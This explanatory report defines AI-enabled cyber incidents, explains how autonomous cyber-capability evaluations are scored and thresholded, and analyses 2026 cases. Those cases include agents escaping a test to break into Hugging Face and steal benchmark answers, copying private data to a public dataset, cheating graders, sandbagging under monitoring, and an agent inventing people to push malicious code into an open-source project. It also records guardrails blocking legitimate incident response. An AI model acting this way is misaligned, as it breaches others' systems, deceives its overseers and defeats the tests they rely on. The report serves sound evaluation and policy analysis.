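# Defining and classifying AI-enabled cyber incidents and autonomous cyber-capability evaluations

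## Cyber incidents, capability evaluations and AI agents

An AI-enabled cyber incident is a cyber incident in which an AI system was the attacker's tool or the source of the action. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, and some of these tests consist of breaking into computers. The same commands can therefore be a test, a crime or an accident. For five days in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face treated an intrusion as a criminal attack and reported it to law enforcement, as Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap*. OpenAI then announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal evaluation, which changed how the event was classified, although the commands in the logs were the same. Classification affects who is liable and who hears about an event; *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena,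 2026) uses this intrusion as its example. It also affects which events enter the statistics, since the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds of state AI laws, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, and incidents of that severity can go entirely unreported.

### Events and incidents

Computer security protects three properties of information: confidentiality (only authorised people can see it), integrity (nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it) and availability (its users can reach it when they need it). An attacker can breach confidentiality by exploiting a flaw in network equipment to access other people's communications, or integrity by tampering with a vendor's software before it goes out to customers. An attacker can also disrupt availability by flooding an online service with connection requests from a botnet, a network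 of hijacked machines, until legitimate users cannot get through. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) list all three cases in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The standard definition of confidentiality already depends on permission. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reproduce the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which is keeping information from unauthorised "individuals, entities, or processes". A process can therefore breach confidentiality without a human operating it.

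Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. An incident is a narrower category still, and they note that it often takes further analysis to determine whether an adverse cybersecurity event points to one. For example, a hundred failed logins in a minute may come from a break-in attempt or a misconfigured printer. Incidents can also be recognised late or missed entirely. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and that the two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed.

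### The US definition, clause by clause

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 statute on federal information security, now codified at 44 U.S.C. 3552, *Definitions*. An event is an incident if it meets either of the definition's two clauses.

The first clause covers any "occurrence" that "actually or imminently" endangers, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It does not specify an actor or require intent, so it can apply whether a person, a script or an AI agent caused the occurrence, and to accidents as well as attacks. Nor does it require damage. Nelson and colleagues list the case of an intruder who obtains administrator credentials at a cloud software company, which is an incident even before the intruder opens any customer's file. The phrase "without lawful authority"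 excludes the work of hired security testers.

The second clause is much wider. It covers any actual or imminent breach of the law, of an organisation's security policies and procedures, or of its rules on acceptable use, whether or not data is in danger. An employee who lends a colleague a password against company rules has therefore caused an incident, even if the colleague never logs in. Read literally, "law" includes laws unrelated to computers, but the surrounding provisions all concern information security, which suggests a narrower reading.

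This second clause is hard to apply to AI because an agent can break its operator's rules without touching anyone else's machine. Whether that is a cybersecurity incident depends on whether the broken rule counts as a security policy. The statutory section defines integrity, confidentiality and availability but not "security policy", so an instruction typed into a test prompt ("stay on this network") might or might not count as one.

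Congress wrote the definition for federal agencies. NIST's guide is intended for many kinds of organisation, and those that aren't federal agencies may use it voluntarily. Calling something an incident in NIST's sense does not by itself require a company to report it to anyone.

### Authorisation

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before attackers do. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry describes the work as often involving "issuing real attacks on real systems and data", with the tools and techniques that actual attackers use. Someone who saw only the network traffic could not reliably tell a good penetration test from an unauthorized intrusion.

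The difference is permission, and permission has limits. In several of the glossary's definitions, testers work "under specific constraints". In practice the parties write these down. A NIST (2008) bulletin on security testing describes rules of engagement, the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties agree on before a test starts. The systems and actions they agree on make up the scope. A tester who follows a connection from the client's server to a supplier's server has left the scope, and a command that was legitimate on the first server is an intrusion on the second. The client cannot authorize it afterwards, because the client never had the power to give permission for the supplier's server.

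The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking statute, imposes both criminal and civil liability for unauthorised access. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging good-faith security research, which it defines as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The policy covers only criminal charges, so it does not remove civil liability. It matters most for researchers whom the system's owner did not invite, since invited testers already have authorisation.

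AI agents strain this arrangement because the statute was written with human hackers in mind. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in July that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime, but that the question becomes more complex when the actor is an autonomous agent. A federal appeals court has since answered part of that question, the news site Techdirt reported in *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Under the hacking statute, the person does the accessing, not the agent, so the user might violate the law but the agent cannot. The person's intent remains in question. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, found legal experts who expect an extremely high burden for any criminal case over the 2026 test intrusions, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models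 to hack into other networks. Civil liability may be easier to establish. An executive at the software company Ivanti suggested to Tucker a comparison with a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting an attack but knowing that one could happen.

The text of a command doesn't show whether the person using it has permission, so automated filters have the same difficulty as an observer of network traffic. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July intrusion, they asked commercial AI models to analyze the attacker's commands and code, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the analysis. Siddik (2026) explains in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, that the guardrails could not distinguish incident response from misuse.

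### Agents, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software that can act on that text. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The standard US definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency. *Key Practices* defines agents as systems that can take in information from their surroundings and "autonomously execute actions" there to reach a set goal. An agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. A larger agent may contain several sub-agents. The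 operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its task.

The document uses the term "SI agent", where SI stands for super intelligence. The change from "AI" to "SI" is recent. NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026, and in November it announced the workshop's report under the title *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). For classification, an SI agent in these documents is the same kind of thing as an AI agent elsewhere.

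Siddik argues that the loop shifts the security question from what a model can do in one exchange to what happens once an agent remembers earlier steps, takes in untrusted content and is close to passwords and network connections. Siddik calls a model "cyber-capable" if, when set up as an agent, it can perform offensive security tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The term describes only capability, so a cyber-capable model may have no tendency to attack and may never have harmed anyone.

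Developers commonly test a model's cyber capabilities with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which human security specialists also use for training. In Anthropic's description of its own tests, the model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and has since added harder tests. CTF tasks are awkward to classify because they instruct the agent to attack by design. An agent that attacks is following its instructions, and is at fault only if it chooses the wrong target.

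The target is normally in a cyber range, an artificial network for practising or measuring attacks. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, an introductory leaflet, describes a simulated version of an organisation's network, systems and applications, joined to a simulated internet that can include web pages and email. Some ranges also contain real hardware. The leaflet calls the result a "safe, legal environment". Attacks inside a closed range are clearly authorised, because the people running the exercise control everything that can be attacked. But if a connection to the real internet is left open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's 2026 tests, the agent can reach machines whose owners have not agreed to take part.

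The agent also cannot easily tell from a target's appearance whether the target is inside or outside the test range. Designers deliberately make ranges realistic, since a test full of obvious props would poorly predict performance in real settings. Anthropic acknowledges that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence to a model that the target lies outside the simulation.

Anthropic runs these tests without some of the safeguards that protect its public products, and OpenAI did the same in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach. The missing safeguards are chiefly classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. Developers leave them out because a classifier that blocks the agent's commands also affects its score. The developer would then not know what the model could do if somebody bypassed the classifier. Developers also need to know what the model can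 do before deciding how strong the public safeguards should be.

"Safeguards off" can mean more than one thing. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents ran without classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. An intrusion during a test has different implications for the public product depending on which version was running. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents. Without those safeguards, containment depends much more on the isolation of the test range, so Siddik treats the test environment as part of the security boundary.

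### Tool, target and source

AI can play three roles in a cyber incident. It is the attacker's tool when a criminal uses a model to help break into a company. It is the target when someone steals a model or poisons its training data. It is the source of the incident when an agent breaks into a system without an attacker's direction.

NIST staff Raunak and Cihon (2026) started from two categories in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for the May workshop: "AI as the object", meaning attacks on AI systems, and "AI as the subject", meaning harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. Examples of the second category include a state actor running offensive cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend. This grouping works for a general register of AI harms, but an investigator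 of a break-in needs to separate misuse from malfunction, because misuse has a culprit to find and malfunction may not. The AI system's role is then "tool" in cases of misuse and "source" in cases of malfunction.

"Source" and "target" can both apply to one event because they can describe different systems. NIST, NSA and CISA make this distinction when they define a "control incident" as an agent's significant breach of its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into a third party's server without being directed to do so causes both kinds of incident.

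An AI system can also change roles during an incident. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the text redirects the agent. The agent is first a target and then a tool. It is not the source in the sense used here, because the instruction came from an adversary, even though the agent's operator never asked for what it did. Other cases are harder to classify. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they count it as misuse when someone obtains an uncensored version of a model through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. The original model's developer might well call that theft.

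Definitions written for AI as a target do not transfer well to the other two roles. Bieringer and colleagues define an "AI security incident" as one in which the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system is "actually or potentially affected", resulting in harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. They note that this wording includes potential compromises, and therefore the results of red teaming (authorised attacks carried out as tests), and that a stricter version may be desirable. Under their current definition a successful test can be an incident, whereas the first clause of the US statute excludes the same test because it is done with "lawful authority".

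"AI-enabled cyber incident" here means an incident in which AI is the tool or the source. Attacks on AI systems are discussed only for contrast. The term applies regardless of how autonomously the AI acts. It covers an intrusion into a company's network that began with one phishing email a fraudster had a chatbot polish, as well as an intrusion that an agent carried out entirely alone.

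## How autonomous cyber-capability evaluations are defined and scored

An autonomous cyber-capability evaluation is a test in which an AI agent attempts offensive security tasks with little or no human help. The result is usually a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In both benchmarks, the agent must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Such a percentage means little unless the tester specifies the task, the environment, the tools, the human help allowed, the budget of time and attempts, the success condition, and whether the model's safeguards are on.

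### What a tester has to specify

A task's wording affects scores because it can contain part of the answer. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets its tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, an agent attacking a web application receives only the application's address. At the next it also learns which pages have vulnerabilities, and at the easiest it learns the type of each vulnerability. The best system tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks, and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On tasks that begin from a foothold inside a company network, hints raised its score from 31.7% to 46.3%. Siddik cites an older result with a wider gap, in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known critical flaws when given a description of each, and 7% without the descriptions.

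People can also help the agent during the run. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta ran a small coding model, CWM, and three other downloadable models on ten machines from Hack The Box, a website where people practise breaking into computers. The testers told the agent what kinds of vulnerability to expect and which steps to take, and whenever it failed a step, they gave it the answer and let it try the next one. The four models completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average, but none fully compromised a single machine, so they can look halfway competent or useless depending on which result is cited.

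Meta gave its agents only a command line and Python, and acknowledges that this may underestimate what they could do with specialised software. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that a good match between model and scaffold improved results by up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attack and defend at once. A score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

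The budget limits how long an agent may work, usually in minutes, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Meta allowed 15 minutes per attempt because its models rarely succeeded after that, but stronger models keep improving for much longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release, and its *More compute, more capability* argues that a single score does not show how much computing the tester allowed. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, with notable gains in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests using the raw score at any reasonable budget if extra spending barely changes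 it, and a metric that accounts for spending if the score changes a lot. By that rule, Meta's figures for small models can be reported alone, while a frontier model's score should be reported with its budget.

Success conditions differ even between tests that look alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the scoring rule for ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent makes five attempts at each flaw and can earn up to 16 marks for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of its own choosing. If any attempt reaches the last stage, the flaw is scored 16 out of 16. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but took control through a different one that it had apparently seen in training, which also earns full marks under the rule.

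Automatic graders also make mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably trace an attack to the intended flaw, so OpenAI had a second AI agent audit each run. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by AI agents in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A grader that checks only the final answer would count many such runs as solved.

Safeguards lower scores because a refusal normally counts as a failure. In OpenAI's system card, Astra scored 48% on a biology troubleshooting test and 63% after an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its exploit results reflect "Daybreak Blue" access, a programme for defensive work, and not the default product. Those results therefore come from a version of Astra that most customers cannot use.

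The environment is everything around the target, including its defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion tasks, which require the agent to avoid detection. Because the tasks differ, the gap does not cleanly measure how defences affect a score, but it does suggest that tests without monitoring leave out a skill at which Astra is weaker.

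Testers also have to specify whether they are measuring what an agent can do or what it tends to do. OpenAI added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after those targets in 56% of tests when run without production safeguards. Astra never went after them. Although the test reuses capability tasks, the 56% measures a tendency to cheat, and a low rate would not show that a model is unable to attack.

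### Repeated attempts and long chains

Pass@10 is the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, pass@10 is 1 - 0.7^10, or about 97%. Meta uses this measure for its cyber tests on the grounds that real attackers have multiple opportunities.

Suppose an attack has eight independent steps and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. It completes the whole attack with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%. If it can make up to ten independent attempts from the beginning, the chance of at least one complete success is 1 - 0.83^10, or about 84%. A tester who scores each step separately would report 80%. A report on what the agent "can do" could use any of these three figures.

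Both calculations assume independence, which is their weak point. One model's attempts at the same task are limited by the same gaps in its abilities. If an agent averages 30% because it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, its score is still 30% when it gets ten attempts at each task. Steps in an attack also depend on each other, since an agent that finds an administrator's password early will find later steps easier. Against a live target, a failed first attempt may raise an alarm, which makes the second less likely to work.

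In real results, the score depends heavily on the choice of measure. ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts, so an agent with only a 56% chance of full success on each independent attempt at every flaw would have an even chance of a perfect score. Astra is probably more reliable than that, because it reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In AISI's simulated corporate attack, "The Last Ones", Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and, AISI reported, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

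Ten attempts is also a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same cyber range in 2 of 10 attempts, and that difference alone doesn't show that Mythos Preview was the better attacker.

### Types of test

The least realistic tests are question-and-answer tests, which measure a model's knowledge of security. CyberMetric, for example, has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions. These tests are easy to run and mark, but they don't require the model to carry out any security tasks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that leading models scored about 70% on knowledge tests, which the researchers regarded as saturated, but only 20% to 40% in contests that combined attack and defence. Among the four models in Meta's figures, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on a multiple-choice test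 (70.5%) but the lowest on practical hacking challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest multiple-choice score (61.4%) but the highest on the hacking challenges.

Those practical challenges were Cybench's capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which come from past professional-level competitions in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. CTF tasks test whether an agent can act on its knowledge, and the flag makes success easy to check. They leave out most of a real intrusion, including finding a worthwhile target and moving from one machine to the next. Their difficulty ratings are based on how quickly people solved them, which doesn't always match how hard they are for AI. For example, three of Meta's four models did better on Cybench's hard tasks than on its medium ones.

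Scores on CTF tasks have risen so fast that some of the tests are no longer useful. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the set as saturated. Small models remain far behind, and the four in Meta's May 2026 report solved between 7 and 11 of Cybench's 40 tasks. AISI's own suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

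Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws in real software. In some, the agent has to find a flaw. In others, it is given a known flaw and has to write a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. ExploitGym is a large benchmark of the second kind, with 898 cases drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Siddik reports that the best results as of July 2026 were 157 cases (17%) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5, so Astra's 42.4% was a large jump within a couple of months. These benchmarks are closer to professional security research than CTF puzzles are. But a working exploit is only one part of an attack, and ExploitBench runs V8 without the rest of the browser.

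Multi-step cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out the separate steps of an attack in sequence. "The Last Ones" is a network of about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" when AISI first tested GPT-5.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. AISI now reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, so they don't measure how often an agent could break in.

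AgentCyberRange also covers the break-in, but scores the two stages as separate tracks. Liu and colleagues assembled 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks have antivirus-style defences or honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder. GPT-5.5 achieved the best scores, 16.1% and 31.7% without extra hints. It is older than Astra, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

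Human-uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps a person. Researchers usually give the same tasks to two similar groups, one with the AI and one without, and compare success rates or completion times. The results can differ from the AI's performance on its own, because an agent that fails every task alone might still help a novice a great deal, and one that solves every task might add little for an expert who could already do the work. But a small group of volunteers working for a few days can't represent a criminal gang, and the results become outdated quickly as models improve. Such studies also cost far more than a benchmark run. Neither the cyber evidence that OpenAI lists for Astra nor Meta's evidence for CWM includes one, even though several developers define their danger thresholds in terms of uplift.

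### How scores become named levels

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, which describe capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording in force in January 2026. OpenAI repeated its Critical threshold in September, and Meta repeated its two main ones in May.

| Framework and level | Operative words | What the label depends on |
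|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Automation of attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical (first condition) | "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Autonomous development of exploits for unknown flaws |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much the model adds to high-impact attacks |
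| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Help to attackers, or replacement of them |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Automated takeover of a whole company network |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | "before defenders can find and patch them" | Speed at exploiting unknown critical flaws |

The levels also have different consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development. Google DeepMind (2025, later updated) announced an additional lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", in certain domains from 17 April 2026. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

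The same result can meet one of these definitions but not another. An agent given only a high-level goal might carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended company, but need a year and an enormous computing budget to do it. It would meet OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which covers "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and sets no limit on time or cost. It would not meet Meta's scenario for Cyber 1, which requires the attack to be quick or much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market.

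The frameworks disagree in the opposite direction about a model that only gives advice. If its advice were very good, it could meet Microsoft's Critical level, which includes meaningful uplift to "a low-skilled actor's ability" to find and exploit major vulnerabilities. It could not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the model to do the work itself. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its cyber risk category partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which could well include such a model.

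OpenAI's explanations of its levels have also varied. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said that High covers models able to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) That is close to Critical, which differs mostly in the number of systems and the absence of human help. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". An agent whose operator corrected its course once a day would meet the paraphrase but not the definition.

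The Astra rating also depended on judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it was Critical. Part of the new evidence came from experts who watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and build complete attacks on both. Irregular, by contrast, reported that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if "fully hardened" means something stricter than "hardened", but then the threshold depends on a word that testers use differently. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

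Government institutes mostly avoid assigning danger levels. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades tasks by the human experience they typically require, with "apprentice" meaning less than a year and "expert" meaning ten years or more. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An expert-level score therefore indicates how hard the task is for people, but not whether the model is safe to release.

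The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the leading closed American models and found that it trailed them on cyber capability. Meta also uses comparisons to make safety decisions, and it placed CWM within its "moderate" risk threshold largely because CWM did no better than models anyone could already download. As those models improve, a model more capable than CWM could be given the same label.

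### From a score to real-world risk

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Cyber evaluations involve two inferences, first from a score to a capability and then from that capability to real-world risk.

Scores can exaggerate what an agent would achieve outside the test. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts. The tasks also have known solutions. An agent in a CTF exercise can rely on there being a flag and a designed way to reach it, whereas a real intruder may spend weeks on a network that has no usable way in. And solutions to old tasks may have been in the training data, which is why OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score was inflated.

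OpenAI tested for memorisation by building a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Memorisation may have inflated the original score, but it cannot explain most of the improvement over the earlier model.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that several models score close to 100% and it can no longer show which is strongest or how far their abilities extend. OpenAI dropped its internal CTF set and the CVE-Bench benchmark for this reason. A perfect score on a saturated test is best read as a minimum for a model's performance on that kind of task.

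Scores can also be too low because of under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone cannot show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b responded to some challenges with general strategies instead of acting, possibly because of its safety training. Meta suggests that this contributed to the model's 0% score on Cybench's hard tasks. Meta also did no malicious fine-tuning, which a determined attacker might use to remove refusals. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that even the best models had not reached a plateau on AISI's ranges at the largest token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token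 budgets to understand recent models.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra sandbagged in its cyber tests, where it scored very high, but it makes a low score from a similar model less reassuring.

One verified success proves that an agent could do a task under the test conditions, while a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with that scaffold and budget. Evaluations are therefore much better at showing that a capability exists than at ruling one out, which makes it harder for a developer to justify calling a model safe because it scored poorly.

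Ranges with defenders are more realistic than undefended ones. In AgentCyberRange, agents triggered honeypots, left warning signs and often failed to finish long chains of steps, all of which an undefended range would have missed. But they also altered their attacks to get past host defences, and found vulnerabilities that the designers had not put there, including a previously unknown flaw in the popular program ComfyUI. Irregular's 52% result for evasion is similarly useful because it measures going unnoticed separately from breaking in.

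This reply addresses much of the objection about undefended targets but less of the objection about risk. A simulated defender follows the designers' idea of what a security team does, while real teams vary from excellent to nonexistent. Many real organisations are easier targets than a hardened test system, as the weak passwords in Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed. An agent that scores 0% against full hardening could still do a lot of damage to these less protected organisations.

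Risk also depends on factors that no test of the model measures, such as who has access to it, what they want and how quickly defenders repair flaws. Jackson and colleagues propose combining these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those leading into it. Evaluation results would supply some of the probabilities, and data on attackers and defences would supply others. They illustrate the method with phishing. Unlike a bare threshold, the network shows the assumptions that link a score to harm, although somebody still has to estimate each one.

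Testing in working organisations is another way to get better evidence. The British government has started to explore frontier models in its own cyber defence because, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), evaluation in synthetic environments gives "a limited understanding" of real-world use. The same argument applies to attack, where the most realistic target is a real organisation with its own staff and systems, though testers need its permission first.

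## What separates an evaluation from a real operation

An operation here means an intrusion that someone carries out for gain, such as money or secrets, while evaluators run an evaluation to learn about the agent. People who discuss the 2026 incidents use at least five tests to tell the two apart, but seldom state them. They look at the operator's purpose, the consent of the target's owner, the isolation of the test environment, the instructions the agent received, or the effects on the target. These tests often lead to different classifications of the same event. This section starts with the intrusion at Hugging Face because its label changed within a week.

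### How the Hugging Face intrusion changed its label

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had detected an intrusion into its production systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. An autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, but the company did not know which model powered it. The company thought it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a downloadable model that had none. Both explanations assume that an adversary chose a model for the attack. The disclosure refers to "the attacker" throughout and likens the event to the "agentic attacker" scenario that the security industry had forecast.

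Hugging Face noted that the intruder's framework appeared to be built on software for security research, which was one clue that the event was a test. But this was weak evidence, because criminals can use research tools too. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the event as a new kind of attack in which an agent carried out the whole operation, whereas earlier attackers had used AI for individual tasks.

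A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison (2026), citing a conference talk that OpenAI gave in August, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI began stopping its active evaluation runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly described a break-in.

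On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it later described as an internal research prototype. It had been running them on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with reduced safeguards. The agents left their test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them. OpenAI used both labels in the title of its announcement, which refers to a "security incident during model evaluation".

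Other organisations still used the word "attack", in a sense that doesn't require a human attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), released six days later, calls the event "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack" and also states that no human directed it. METR (2026), which independently investigated the agents' behaviour, also describes an agent "joining the attack on Hugging Face".

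The announcement changed the attribution from an unknown model to a named company. It also changed the presumed attacker from a criminal to a group of agents whose operator had not asked for the intrusion, and the presumed intent from theft or sabotage to cheating on a test. A criminal with a working tool would probably have tried it on other companies, whereas OpenAI could shut its agents down. Hugging Face could also now ask OpenAI what had happened, and the two companies began investigating together.

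The agents had still entered without authorisation and taken credentials, and Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The list of known losses grew after the event came to be called a test, when OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Under the first clause of the US definition, which disregards actor and intent, the event was a cybersecurity incident on 16 July and remained one on 21 July.

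### Two other tests that reached real targets

On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted outside the scope of a cyber test. The agents had not escaped from anything, since AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 out-of-scope actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

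In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within about an hour AISI had declared a security incident and stopped every run. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it says only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases.

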